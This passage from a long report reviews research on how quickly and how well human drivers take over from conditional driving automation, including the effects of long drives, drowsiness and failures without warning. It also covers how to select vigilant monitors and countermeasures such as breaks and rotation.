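1 − Φ((ln *B* − μ) / σ),

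with Φ as in the lapse model. The median is about 2.7 seconds. One driver in 20 takes longer than 5.8 seconds, and one in 100 takes longer than about eight. A budget of five seconds leaves about 9 percent of drivers late, seven seconds about 2 percent, and ten seconds about 0.3 percent.

This calculation treats takeover time as fixed, but drivers take longer when they have more time. Goodridge and colleagues cite two reviews in which takeover time rose by 0.27 and 0.33 seconds for each extra second available. The calculation also counts a driver as on time if the first input comes just before impact, too late to avoid a collision. In an experiment that Liang and colleagues describe, drivers needed at least four seconds between taking over and reaching the obstacle to keep collisions below the researchers' limit.

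The next table corrects for each fault separately. The pacing column assumes that the three-second average applies to a seven-second budget and changes by 0.3 seconds for each second added to or removed from the budget.

| Time budget | No input in time | No input in time, with pacing | Less than 4 seconds left after first input, without pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 9% | 4% | 98% |
| 7 seconds | 2% | 2% | 41% |
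| 10 seconds | 0.3% | 1% | 4% |

The 98 percent does not predict how many drivers would crash, because drivers given five seconds hurry, and many can brake or swerve successfully in less than four. The last column does show that a seven-second budget may leave little time for the manoeuvre, even though only 2 percent of drivers fail to act in time.

Pacing makes extra time look less useful than it is, because a driver who chooses to wait is in less danger than one who has only just looked up. The delay also seems to level off. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, average takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds with a 3-second time budget to 2.98 seconds with 7 and 3.47 seconds with 11, but was 3.08 seconds with 15. The percentages leave out drivers who never respond.

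### Adding a buffer to the predicted takeover time

Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict how long the driver will need and add a buffer:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer.

The prediction could use the traffic, the position of the driver's hands and feet, and where the driver is looking. A driver with a phone in hand on a crowded road would then get an earlier request than one watching an empty road.

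Liang and colleagues estimated a suitable buffer by subtracting the typical takeover time from the time budget that researchers had suggested in each of ten experiments. The buffer averaged 6.00 seconds and the takeover time 2.65, for a total time budget of about 8.7 seconds. This average depends heavily on which budgets researchers happened to try. In eight of the ten experiments, the suggested budget was the longest one tested, the only one tested, or longer than any tested, so those experiments couldn't show whether drivers need even more time.

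Adding a fixed buffer to the average takeover time also leaves slow drivers with less time for the manoeuvre. With the invented distribution above, a six-second buffer gives a budget of nine seconds. The average driver then has six seconds for the manoeuvre, but one driver in 20 has 3.2 seconds or less. An adaptive system avoids this only if it can predict which drivers will be slow. Cameras that track the driver's gaze may help, but Liang and colleagues describe the evidence for them as still emerging.

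They also argue that takeover outcomes follow an inverted U, improving as the time budget grows and then getting worse when it is unnecessarily long. Experiments support the improvement, but the decline is mostly a hypothesis, and the curve is a sketch that nobody has fitted to data. The decline largely reflects inefficiency and a worse experience for the driver, while safety stays high.

Huang and Pitts have suggested that early takeover requests could become dangerous if drivers see no reason for them and ignore them as false alarms. But older drivers in a study by Yin and Pan preferred 45 seconds of warning to 15. The evidence is too weak to justify shortening the warning time that slow responders need. It better supports telling drivers why they need to take over and how long they have.

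The car can't always give the driver the ideal warning time. At 120 km/h it covers 333 metres in ten seconds, and its sensors may not detect a stationary wreck that far ahead, particularly if another vehicle is in the way. Map data can give ample notice of a motorway exit but not of a crash that has just happened.

### The warning time that UN rules require

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, sets rules for conditional automation that keeps a car in its lane. It originally allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. After requesting a takeover, the car must keep driving, and the request must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no sooner than ten seconds after the request unless there is a severe failure. In the basic version of this manoeuvre, the car slows down in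 its lane, normally at no more than 4 m/s², and stops with its hazard lights on.

For a planned event such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 while braking at 4 m/s². The request must therefore come at least 524 metres ahead, or 14.5 seconds at the original speed. At 60 km/h, the same calculation gives about 200 metres, or 12 seconds.

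The car must request a takeover as soon as it detects an unexpected hazard, and if a collision is imminent, it must brake or swerve by itself. Otherwise, it must wait at least ten seconds after the request for the driver to take over, but this does not guarantee the driver ten seconds of warning before the hazard. The regulation has changed several times, so an assessor should check which version applies to the car.

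If the car can still control itself, the fallback manoeuvre leaves the late drivers in the table in a stationary car instead of letting them hit the obstacle. A car stopped in a motorway lane is dangerous too, but an assessor should estimate that risk separately from the risk of a missed takeover. The manoeuvre offers much less protection to a driver who responds in time and then swerves without checking the next lane, because the automation has handed over control by then.

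## Takeovers after long drives, after sleep and without a warning

Most takeover experiments use people who are wide awake, have been in the car for only a few minutes and hear a clear alert. A real backup operator may have none of these advantages. A long automated drive probably adds between half a second and a second to takeover time. The results for drowsiness conflict, and outcomes are worst when the car gives no alert.

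### Longer automated drives

Feldhütter and colleagues compared takeovers after 5 and 20 minutes of automated driving in a simulator. Takeover times were only about 0.1 seconds longer after the longer drive, according to *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022).

Pipkorn and colleagues made a similar comparison on a test track near Gothenburg. Seventeen Volvo employees played a game on a tablet for 4.5 or 14 minutes while a driver secretly drove the car from the back seat to simulate the automation. The car then requested a takeover, and five to seven seconds later a narrow path between traffic cones came into view. No one crashed, but participants took longer to switch off the automation after the longer drive, largely because four of them did not hold down two steering-wheel buttons for the required 0.6 seconds and had to try again. Without those four, the average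 time after the longer drive was 3.12 seconds instead of 3.53.

An hour of automated driving seems to have a larger effect. In *Long automated driving phase affects take-over performance*, by Bourrelly, Jacobé de Naurois and colleagues (2019), 30 people watched a film of their choice in a moving simulator during automated drives of ten minutes, an hour and another ten minutes. After the hour, they were drowsier, reacted more slowly and swerved more sharply to avoid the obstacle. The order of the drives makes this finding more convincing, because people are usually slowest at their first takeover, which here followed a short drive.

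*Getting back in the loop* (Portron, Perrotte and colleagues, 2024) tested four drive durations, with a different group for each. Fifty-one students watched an action film in a fixed simulator until the car requested a takeover. The car ahead then braked hard, leaving 8.3 seconds until a collision. After a ten-minute break, each student repeated the drive. The table gives the results of the first drive.

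| Experiment | Drivers | Automated drive | Mean takeover time | Driving afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipkorn and colleagues, test track | 17 | 4.5 minutes | 2.91 s | No crashes |
| | The same 17 | 14 minutes | 3.53 s | No crashes |
| Portron and colleagues, simulator | 13 | 5 minutes | 3.21 s | 15% crashed |
| | 13 | 15 minutes | 3.47 s | No crashes |
| | 13 | 45 minutes | 4.07 s | 23% crashed |
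| | 12 | 60 minutes | 4.51 s | 8% crashed |
| Bourrelly and colleagues, simulator | 30 | 60 minutes instead of 10 | About 0.5 s longer | Sharper avoidance |

Takeover times rose steadily across Portron's four groups, but the groups were small enough for this to be chance. When the researchers combined the four groups into two, people who had watched for 45 or 60 minutes took 4.33 seconds and the others took 3.35. Chance is unlikely to explain that difference, although the researchers combined the groups only after seeing the trend. On the second drive, the difference shrank to about half a second and was no longer statistically significant.

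Portron and colleagues concluded that performance does not decline steadily with duration, because more people crashed after 5 minutes than after 15. But in a group of 13, 15 percent is only two people. Over both drives, the reported percentages correspond to 4 crashes among the 26 people with shorter drives and 10 among the 25 with longer ones. This suggests that long drives do worsen performance, though the difference could still be due to chance. An earlier comparison of 25- and 50-minute rides, which Pipkorn and colleagues cite, also found worse driving after the longer ride.

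### Passive fatigue

An uneventful drive can tire people who have slept well. Psychologists call this passive fatigue, meaning tiredness from having too little to do. Hard work and lack of sleep cause other kinds of tiredness.

*Tiredness and level 3*, from the German insurers' accident researchers (UDV), describes an experiment on passive fatigue. Tobias Vogelpohl and Mark Vollrath tested 60 people in a simulator. Half had slept about five hours and drove in the evening, while the other half had slept about eight and drove during the day. Within each group, half drove by hand and half sat in a car that drove itself, with no phone or other task. Trained observers rated their tiredness from video.

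Half of the short sleepers who sat idle in an automated car were moderately tired after about 20 minutes, and half of the rested drivers after about 35. Short sleepers who drove by hand took about 40 minutes to reach that level, roughly as long as rested drivers with automation. Rested people driving by hand showed few signs of tiredness even after an hour.

The automated car requested a takeover when heavy rain began. Within a second, 90 percent of the drivers had looked at the road. It took three to four seconds for 90 percent to have their hands and feet in place, and six to seven for 90 percent to switch off the automation. But they took 12 to 15 seconds to check a mirror and the speedometer, up to six seconds longer than manual drivers in the same situation. UDV treats these glances as signs that a driver understands what is happening.

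On this evidence, UDV recommends a limit of 15 minutes for Level 3 driving without another activity. The main evidence for this limit is how tired the drivers looked. When the car ahead braked five seconds after the takeover request, drivers who had just taken over coped about as well as those who had been driving the whole time. The experiment is better evidence for giving tired drivers a longer warning than for banning longer drives.

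### Very drowsy drivers on a motorway

*Highly automated driving*, a German motorway study by Weinbeer, Baur and colleagues, found no delay in takeovers even in people who were close to sleep. The researchers seated Audi employees on the left of a right-hand-drive car, behind a dummy steering wheel and pedals, while an investigator on the other side of a curtain drove. They asked participants to avoid caffeine beforehand and played relaxing music.

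Of the 30 people whose drowsiness the researchers could rate, 19 became extremely drowsy, after 42 minutes on average. At this level, people closed their eyes for four seconds or more, or drifted in and out of sleep. Nine people received takeover requests while alert, while drowsy and while extremely drowsy. They put their hands on the wheel after 1.74 seconds when alert and 1.49 seconds when extremely drowsy. The eight with complete steering data turned the wheel fully after 2.09 seconds when alert and 1.72 seconds when extremely drowsy.

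Practice may have hidden a delay caused by drowsiness, because the takeover request at the highest level of drowsiness always came last. To check, the researchers compared drowsy people who had already had one request with others who had not. They found no difference, but the comparison involved only 22 people and could not rule out a modest effect.

The task was also an easy one, turning a dummy wheel in response to brake lights on a display, so the study could not test whether participants would have checked their mirrors or kept a real car steady. Some very drowsy participants made a startled sound when the request came. Weinbeer and colleagues also describe a simulator experiment in which sleepiness affected the car's sideways acceleration but not takeover time. Drowsiness may therefore harm takeover quality more than speed.

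Experiments that compare short and long drives may understate the effect of drowsiness, because people tire at very different rates and a group that has driven for an hour includes both sleepy and alert people. One of Weinbeer's participants was drowsy within five minutes, while seven never became drowsy.

### Staying awake by doing something else

Another activity can prevent passive fatigue, but the driver then has to look up from it. In an experiment by Schömig and colleagues, summarised by Weinbeer and colleagues, drivers with nothing to do grew drowsier, but those given a quiz did not. Films seem less effective, since people in both hour-long film experiments grew drowsy. An activity that requires regular answers probably works better than passive watching.

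UDV found that tired drivers with nothing to do generally took about as long to resume control as alert drivers who were absorbed in another task. The tired drivers were faster only in their first glance at the road, because they were often already facing it and didn't have to look away from a task.

An engaging task is probably better than boredom for a Level 3 driver who will get a clear alert and at least ten seconds to respond. Looking up from the task may delay the response by a second, but a driver who falls asleep may not respond at all. The same task is dangerous for a Level 2 driver or a test driver, who may get no alert.

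### Drivers who have been asleep

People are often groggy and slow to think just after waking, a state sleep researchers call sleep inertia. A driver in this state may reach for the wheel promptly but take longer to understand the traffic. Takeover time alone would then make the driver look more capable than they are.

Zhang and colleagues pooled a few studies and estimated that closed eyes add 1.19 seconds to takeover time. This estimate may not apply to sleep, because people can close their eyes without falling asleep. The drowsiness experiments also leave the effect of sleep uncertain. Weinbeer's participants were told to stay awake, so those who dozed probably didn't sleep deeply. UDV designed its experiment to avoid extreme tiredness.

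An assessor can use the extra 1.19 seconds for a driver resting with closed eyes, but not for one who has been asleep for half an hour. It is safer to assume that a sleeping driver will not take over within the usual ten seconds, unless tests with that car and alert show otherwise.

### Failures that drivers expect

Drivers can catch silent failures quickly when they know failures are coming and the car starts to drift. Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns*, tested 30 people in a moving simulator on a three-lane motorway. In each of two 12-minute drives, the automation switched off six times and nudged the steering by 0.2 degrees. A dashboard symbol changed, but no alert sounded. In one drive, people only had to watch the road and read out words from roadside signs. In the other, they also had to find arrows on a touchscreen.

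Participants caught all 360 failures. They responded in an average of 1.49 seconds when they were only watching the road and 2.18 seconds when they also had the arrows (the paper's results section swaps these two figures). The middle of the car crossed into another lane 50 times, 35 of them during the drives with arrows. Participants responded faster on bends, where the car visibly stopped following the road, but 32 of the 50 crossings happened there.

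Drivers would probably take longer to respond in ordinary driving. The researchers had told participants that the automation would fail, and it failed every one to three minutes. Response times fell from 2.21 seconds at the first failure in a drive to 1.57 seconds at the third. A car that has stopped steering also gives an inattentive driver increasingly strong cues as it leaves its lane.

Even a car that issues an alert may leave the driver too little time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars in situations their steering systems could not handle, and reports that the takeover requests came only about half a second before the cars left their lane. Louw's drivers needed about three times that long, even though they were watching the road and expecting a failure.

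### Drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it

A car may also drive smoothly towards something it has not detected. Nothing feels wrong, and the driver has to realise that the car is not going to stop. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments on this problem, with 106 drivers.

In two of the experiments, 76 participants supervised a car that followed another vehicle for 30 minutes. As in the later Gothenburg experiment, a person in the back seat did the driving. The researchers had told participants that the system had limits and that they might have to intervene, for example for objects in the lane. Then the vehicle ahead moved aside and revealed a stationary dummy car or a garbage bag about three seconds away. The test car did not brake or give a warning, and 21 of the 76 participants hit the object.

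*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) examined the video of these drives. All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Most had visibly reacted much earlier, because the object had come into view 11 seconds ahead, before the leading vehicle hid it again. Yet of those who crashed, about a third never put a hand on the wheel, about half never began to steer, and none braked.

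Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not help. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to do so crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who were free to let go. In the experiment that tested both conditions, drivers with their hands on the wheel started steering no earlier than the others.

Crashes depended much more on what drivers expected the car to do. Afterwards, 46 people said they had highly trusted the automation to handle the situation, while 26 had low trust. All 21 crashes were in the high-trust group, and almost everyone who crashed said they had expected the car to act.

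The researchers asked about trust only after the event, and people who had just crashed may have used trust to explain their inaction, which could exaggerate the link. The video evidence still shows that many drivers watched the obstacle approach and did too little or nothing.

Such drivers have noticed the hazard but not realized that they must deal with it. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that someone who expects the car to brake lets an obstacle get closer before intervening. They cite a study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues in which the car ahead braked. Drivers whose cruise control normally kept a safe distance but had failed without warning braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control, who knew that they had to brake themselves.

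Earlier inattention may have contributed to the crashes. About 70 percent of the drivers who crashed had paid relatively little attention to the road during the previous half hour. A driver-monitoring camera might have detected this, but in the last two seconds it would have shown almost everyone looking in the right direction.

More recent simulator work also suggests that drivers wait for the car to act. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people responded to hazards later, and with less time left before a collision, when they used hands-off partial automation than when they drove by hand. Most manual drivers acted while the hazard was still developing.

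### Adjusting an estimate for these conditions

For a long automated drive, an assessor can add half a second to the average takeover time as a central estimate, or one second as a pessimistic one. Even one second can greatly increase the share of late responses. For the customer reading a handheld phone in traffic, it raises the average from 3.75 to 4.75 seconds. If the spread grows in proportion, the share of such customers who have not steered or braked rises from about 2 to 8 percent at eight seconds, and from about 0.6 to 2.6 percent at ten seconds.

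The drowsiness results are harder to reduce to a single figure. UDV's six to seven seconds is the time 90 percent of drivers needed to switch off automation that was still driving safely. Weinbeer's times of under two seconds are averages for a simple response to an urgent signal. The motorway study did not measure driving quality, so it is a poor reason to shorten the warning. UDV's 12 to 15 seconds is the safer planning figure for a tired driver.

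Of the conditions these experiments tested, a failure without a warning probably impairs takeovers most. On the test track, 28 percent of drivers crashed, and the true rate could plausibly be between 19 and 39 percent. Some may have crashed because they had little time to react after the object reappeared, and Pipkorn and colleagues propose repeating the event with an alert to see how many crashes it would prevent. But the short time doesn't fully explain why some drivers who had seen the object earlier never touched the wheel.

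An assessor could start by assuming that, after half an hour of faultless automation, one driver in four will fail to avoid an obstacle straight ahead that the automation does not detect. That figure comes from people who were looking at the road, so it is too low for drivers who are looking at a phone.

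## Individual differences and the selection of monitors

Nearly three-quarters of the drivers on the test track avoided the obstacle that their car did not respond to. Research on predicting who will monitor well is not encouraging for employers who want to hire only such people. Roy Davies and Raja Parasuraman reviewed it in 1982 and called its practical implications "disappointing", as quoted in *Task Engagement and Attentional Resources* (Matthews, Warm and Smith, 2017). Prediction has improved since then, but a typical selection test would probably raise a group's detection rate by only a few percentage points.

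### What differs between people

People differ in how well they detect signals at the start, how steeply their detection declines, and how much their attention varies from moment to moment. An employer should not judge them by the decline alone, because someone whose detection rate falls from 90 percent to 75 percent still catches more signals than someone who stays at 70 percent.

The decline varies widely between people. In *Dopaminergic Polymorphisms Associated with Time-on-Task Declines and Fatigue*, 332 young adults did the PVT, the reaction-time test from sleep research, for 20 minutes. On average they responded 14.2 percent more slowly in the last four minutes than in the first four. One person became 12.9 percent faster, while another took twice as long to respond. These extremes are partly due to chance. But the researchers had excluded seven people with more than 20 lapses or false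 alarms because they suspected them of ignoring the instructions. Some of those seven may have just been very poor at the task.

Esterman and Rothlein measure variation from moment to moment by tracking how far each response time departs from the person's own average. People alternate between steady periods with few errors and erratic periods with more. Two monitors with the same hit rate can therefore differ in how long their lapses last, and longer lapses are more dangerous.

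### Why one person's decline is hard to measure

A decline is the difference between an early score and a late one, and both contain chance error. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between people. If the early and late scores have the same spread and the same reliability *R*, and correlate with each other at *q*, the reliability of the difference is

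(*R* − *q*) / (1 − *q*).

If two scores each have a reliability of 0.9 and their correlation is 0.8, the difference between them has a reliability of only 0.5. This is because subtracting one score from the other removes most of the ability they have in common but keeps the error from both.

Weldon and Shingledecker (2009), in *Vigilant Warrior™*, tested 462 people on a 60-minute watch. The consistency they reported for d′ across the six ten-minute periods implies an average correlation of about 0.84 between periods. People who did well early mostly did well late, so an employer learns more from a person's overall performance than from how it changes during the watch.

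In *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, Luna, Tortajada and colleagues (2022) tested whether people whose executive control declined also lost more hits. They used data from 589 people who spent 33 minutes watching for an arrow that was out of line. The two declines were correlated, but only at 0.14. Overall hit rates on this task have reliabilities above 0.9, but the slope of the hit rate over time had reliabilities of only 0.27 and 0.58 in two samples. Luna and colleagues acknowledged that unreliable slopes might explain the small correlation.

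Even an overall score can change considerably from one session to the next. *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* collects earlier results for the continuous performance test, a common laboratory test of sustained attention. Between sessions, the correlation was 0.42 for the number of missed targets and ranged from 0.51 to 0.73 for responses to non-targets.

### Whether one vigilance test predicts another

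Matthews, Warm and Smith had 229 students do two 12-minute tasks with a short break between them. Both tasks showed pairs of flickering lines. In one task, the signal was a pair with one longer line, so students could compare the two. In the other, both lines were longer, so students had to remember the usual length. Hit rates on the two tasks correlated at 0.59, so they shared about 35 percent of their variation, which is modest for two tasks done with the same display on the same day.

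Scores on less similar tests correlate more weakly. In *Sustained-Paced Finger Tapping*, people took a tapping test and a target-detection test, and corresponding scores correlated at 0.27 to 0.34. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that correlations between watching and listening tasks are often low or not significant, but are higher when both tasks require the same kind of judgement.

The traits that predict performance also change with the task. *Predicting Performance, Subjective States And Coping Strategy In A Vigilance Task* compared sensory with cognitive tasks and had people monitor one, two or four displays. The influence of cognitive traits differed between the two types of task, and that of emotional traits also depended on the number of displays. A selection test should therefore resemble the job as closely as possible.

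### Ability, personality and engagement

Before running their 60-minute watch, Weldon and Shingledecker tested possible predictors on 210 people from psychology classes. Everyone watched pairs of letters for 12 minutes. Half reported any matching pair, and the other half reported only the pair OO, which they had to keep in mind. The table shows how various measures correlated with the number of signals detected.

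| Measure | Any matching pair | Only OO |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Reasoning about sets of letters | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Absent-mindedness and daydreaming | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| Impulsivity | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Engagement before the task | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Engagement after the task | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Coping by concentrating on the task | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Coping by avoidance | −0.43 | −0.30 |

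With 105 people in each group, a correlation below about 0.19 could easily be chance, and none of the personality measures exceeded that. Shaw, Matthews and colleagues (2010), in *Individual differences in vigilance*, also tested 210 people, probably the same ones, and found that personality traits were weak predictors, although extraverts detected fewer signals.

Earlier studies had seemed more promising. Davies and Parasuraman's review reported that introverts are better monitors than extraverts, and in 1977 Thackray and colleagues found signs that people who are easily bored make poorer monitors. In Weldon and Shingledecker's data, however, a low tendency to boredom was part of a broader trait, enjoyment of events, whose correlation with detection was at most 0.09. Helton and colleagues compared optimists with pessimists in 1999, and according to Szalma (2009), the pessimists' performance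 declined more steeply but was no worse overall. Weldon and Shingledecker cite the same experiment as evidence that optimists perform better, which goes further than Szalma's account.

The evidence on working memory is mixed. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* describes it as a strong covariate of vigilance, and Sharpe and Tyndall report that people with high working memory capacity monitor better, particularly when the task is demanding. But Matthews, Warm and Smith cite a 1993 study in which a verbal working memory test did not predict detection, even on a task that required people to remember a standard.

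Task engagement, a combination of energy, motivation and concentration, is a more consistent predictor. Correlations with engagement measured after a task are hard to interpret, because people who notice they are doing badly may lose interest. Engagement measured before the task is a fairer test. It correlated at 0.22 with hit rates on both line tasks, and at 0.20 on each day of a second study by the same researchers.

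That second study also shows that a person's engagement varies with their health. The researchers tested 204 people when they were healthy and again several months later, when 96 of them had a cold. Those with colds detected fewer signals throughout the 12-minute watch, but their detection did not decline more steeply. In a statistical model, lower engagement accounted for the whole effect of colds on detection. A good candidate may therefore monitor poorly on days when they are less engaged.

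### Age, attention disorders and sleep loss

In the largest study of age, Fortenbaugh and colleagues tested about 10,000 people online. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* reports that sensitivity rose gradually until the early forties and then gradually fell, while older people responded more cautiously. The study compared different people at different ages, so the curve does not show how any one person changes with age.

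The test showed photographs that faded into one another. In the version that *Childhood Adversity and Dimensional Variations in Adult Sustained Attention* describes, people press a button for city scenes, which make up 90 percent of the photographs, and do nothing for mountains. As in the SART, where the key press is habitual, a cautious person can avoid errors by holding back. In a job that requires reporting rare signals, the same caution would lead to more missed signals.

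*A multimodal analysis of sustained attention in younger and older adults* (Robison et al., 2022) suggests that age differences may depend on how much a task relies on reacting to what appears rather than controlling one's own responses. It also notes that older adults report less mind wandering. In the takeover experiments that Zhang and colleagues combined, age had no consistent effect on takeover time. An employer would do better to test applicants directly than to set an age limit.

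Groups of patients with attention problems score lower on the photograph test, and scores also correlate with the attention problems that people report in everyday life. Yet Weldon and Shingledecker's measure of absent-mindedness, which included a questionnaire about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), hardly predicted detection, perhaps because the psychology classes they recruited from contained few people with severe symptoms. According to Esterman and Rothlein, problems with arousal, motivation or control may all contribute to ADHD, so a diagnosis alone is a poor guide to how well a particular person will monitor.

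Sleep loss reveals differences between people that an ordinary test may miss. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes a simulated radar task on which detection fell from 100 to 70 percent as time without sleep rose from 6 to 66 hours. Some people are affected much more than others, and Hans Van Dongen and colleagues reported in 2004 that people who coped badly with one night without sleep tended to cope badly with another. This difference in susceptibility matters for night work, but an employer could measure it directly only by keeping applicants awake.

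### Selection tests and trained monitors

Weldon and Shingledecker's work led to Vigilant Warrior, a 45-minute computer test for choosing military monitors. To validate it, they had people watch a map of moving combat vehicles for an hour. A tank with two gun barrels led the middle column, and the barrels appeared for only a twentieth of a second at each update. In one version, people reported barrels of unequal length. Reasoning and vocabulary scores, the short vigilance test and engagement together explained 33 percent of the variation in sensitivity, with the short vigilance test contributing most of this.

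*Predicting battlefield vigilance* (Matthews, Warm and colleagues, 2014), a fuller account of the research, reports that the battery predicted between 24 and 44 percent of the variation in performance, depending on the version of the watch. Standard psychological tests usually predict less than 10 percent. The improvement is substantial, but people took the battery immediately before the watch, so anyone who was tired or keen that day would have been so for both. The validation also took place in a laboratory and does not show how well the battery predicts performance months later.

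Tests for X-ray screeners focus on object recognition. In the X-Ray Object Recognition Test, developed by Adrian Schwaninger and colleagues, applicants look for guns and knives in images of bags. Most people know these shapes, so the test mainly measures how well applicants cope with unusual viewing angles, overlapping objects and clutter. The researchers reported in 2006 that screeners hired with the test detected prohibited items better than those hired without it. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but recognition is a sensible ability to select for. In the airport study by Buser and colleagues, screeners missed about 14 percent of projected threats, although their detection hardly fell over a session at normal load.

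Vigilance also declines in soldiers and other trained monitors. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment by Johnson and McMenemy in which soldiers stood in a simulated foxhole for three hours, watched for pop-up silhouettes of enemy troops and fired a rifle simulator at them. The soldiers took longer to detect targets as the watch went on, and their mood shifted from vigour to fatigue. Johnson and McMenemy recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour or less. Experienced lifeguards detected more drownings than novices, but they also got worse over time. These studies show that capable people still need relief, but not that selection fails, because they did not compare selected with unselected applicants.

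### How much selection can raise detection

The expected gain from a selection test is

gain = *r* × *i* × *s*,

where *r* is the correlation between the test and detection on the job, *s* is the standard deviation of detection among applicants, and *i* is the average test score of those hired, in standard deviations above the applicant average. If scores follow a bell curve and the employer hires the top fifth, *i* is 1.40.

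A test that correlates at 0.3 with detection would then raise the average by 0.3 × 1.40, or 0.42 standard deviations. If we assume that applicants' hit rates have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the gain is about 5 points. The next table gives the gain in percentage points for other cases. The correlation of 0.57 is the military battery's result for sensitivity, so it is optimistic for a hit rate on a later day.

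| Correlation with detection | Hire the top half | Hire the top fifth | Hire the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| 0.57 | 5.5 | 9.6 | 12.0 |

A five-point gain in detection from selecting better monitors is half the size of the usual ten-point vigilance decrement. For an operator who starts a two-hour watch at 85 percent detection, that gain, if it held throughout, would reduce the share of missed signals from about 24 to 19 percent. Selected operators would perform better from the first minute, but their detection would still decline during the watch. The gain would be smaller if nearly all applicants caught most signals, because their detection rates would differ less.

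The people hired would also vary almost as much as the applicants. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation would fall only from 12 points to about 11.6, and roughly a third of those hired would be worse monitors than the average applicant. An employer who needs every operator to reach a minimum standard can't rely on such a test.

### Applicants whom the test rejects

The same test would reject about two-thirds of the applicants who are in the top fifth at monitoring. Many of those rejected would have been better monitors than some of the people hired. This may be acceptable if a missed signal could kill somebody and there are plenty of applicants, but the employer should not describe the rejected applicants as unfit for monitoring.

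A strict cut-off also magnifies small differences between groups. If one group scores 0.3 standard deviations lower on average than another, a cut-off that admits 20 percent of the higher-scoring group admits only about 13 percent of the other, a ratio of about 0.63. US federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact.

Whether the difference is fair depends partly on whether it also exists on the job. A vocabulary test could penalise applicants working in a second language, even if they would spot a fault on a display as well as anyone. Questions about absent-mindedness or ADHD symptoms intrude on applicants' medical privacy, and the answers predicted little in Weldon and Shingledecker's data. A sample of the monitoring task is easier to defend, especially if applicants can practise first, ask for reasonable adjustments and retake the test on another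 day.

### From a short test to a six-month posting

Job applicants have good reason to concentrate during a 12-minute task and to say afterwards that they found it engaging, but neither shows how engaged they will be on an ordinary night shift five months later. Research participants had much less reason to exaggerate their answers, so the correlations for engagement and coping may be weaker when employers use the same questionnaires to hire.

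Short tests can also contain too few signals to measure an individual accurately. If an applicant's true hit rate is 85 percent, chance alone gives the measured rate a standard deviation of about eight points in a test with 20 signals and about 2.5 points in a test with 200. The short laboratory tasks avoid this problem by making signals frequent (one event in four on the line tasks), but this makes the tasks less like watching reliable automation.

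An employer can learn more from a probation period than from the hiring test. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, a screener encountered about nine projected threats an hour, so it would take about 22 hours of screening to encounter 200. Those hours would cover good and bad days and include the effects of boredom and routine.

It is harder to test how much an applicant will come to trust the automation. The drivers who crashed on the test track had come to trust the car during half an hour of faultless driving, and nobody tested whether a questionnaire given beforehand would have identified them. An applicant who seems sceptical at the interview may trust the system as much as everyone else after six months without a failure.

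## Breaks, test signals and other countermeasures

Even carefully selected monitors miss more signals as a watch goes on, and they come to trust automation that never seems to fail. An organisation can start by changing the monitors' schedules, which needs no new equipment. It can then change what they see and do on watch, and finally the automation itself.

### Breaks and rotation

According to *The vigilance decrement*, Norman Mackworth found that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, could reduce or eliminate the decline in detection. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. The obvious schedule is for two operators to alternate every half hour.

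The invented operator from the earlier example, who detects 85 percent of signals when fresh and loses ten percentage points by minute 35, misses about 24 percent of signals in a two-hour watch. If each break restored detection completely, half-hour watches would reduce that to about 20 percent, and quarter-hour watches to about 17.5 percent.

Much shorter breaks may also work. In 1958 Jenkins had people watch a clock for double jumps while pressing a button whenever a light flashed. Without interruptions, they detected fewer jumps and responded more slowly to the flashes as time went on. A 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both effects. These pauses take up about a tenth of the time, compared with half for alternating half hours, but somebody still has to watch during each pause, and a lone driver supervising a car has nobody to do so.

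Breaks do little for people whose detection isn't falling. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) gives more detail on the hour-long simulated screening task in which breaks did not affect detection. The 71 screeners did the task twice, once with threats in half the bags and once with threats in one bag in eight. When threats were rarer, screeners became more cautious over the first 20 minutes, although they already knew how common the threats would be. A break is unlikely to reverse this caution, because a rested screener still remembers that threats are rare.

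European rules let screeners rotate to another job instead of resting, such as searching bags by hand or helping passengers prepare their luggage. Rotation provides variety without extra staff, but the previous job can affect performance in the next one. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people who switched from a slow display to a fast one detected considerably fewer signals than people who watched the fast one throughout. In another, people who went from two monitoring tasks to one did worse just after the change than people who had one task from the start. An operator coming from a busy post may therefore need to overlap for a few minutes with the person they are relieving.

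Having two operators watch at once does not reliably improve detection. Some experiments found that teams detected more signals than individuals, others found no advantage, and in one the teams did worse. If each operator missed 24 percent of signals independently, both would miss the same signal only about 6 percent of the time. But two people looking at the same display tend to find the same signals difficult, and each may rely on the other. In a 1969 study by Klinger, a companion improved a monitor's performance only if the companion could see how well the monitor was doing.

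### Sleep and time of day

Sleep loss causes microsleeps, which a short rest may not prevent. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that the harm from sleep loss is greater at night than during the day, and greatest in the early morning.

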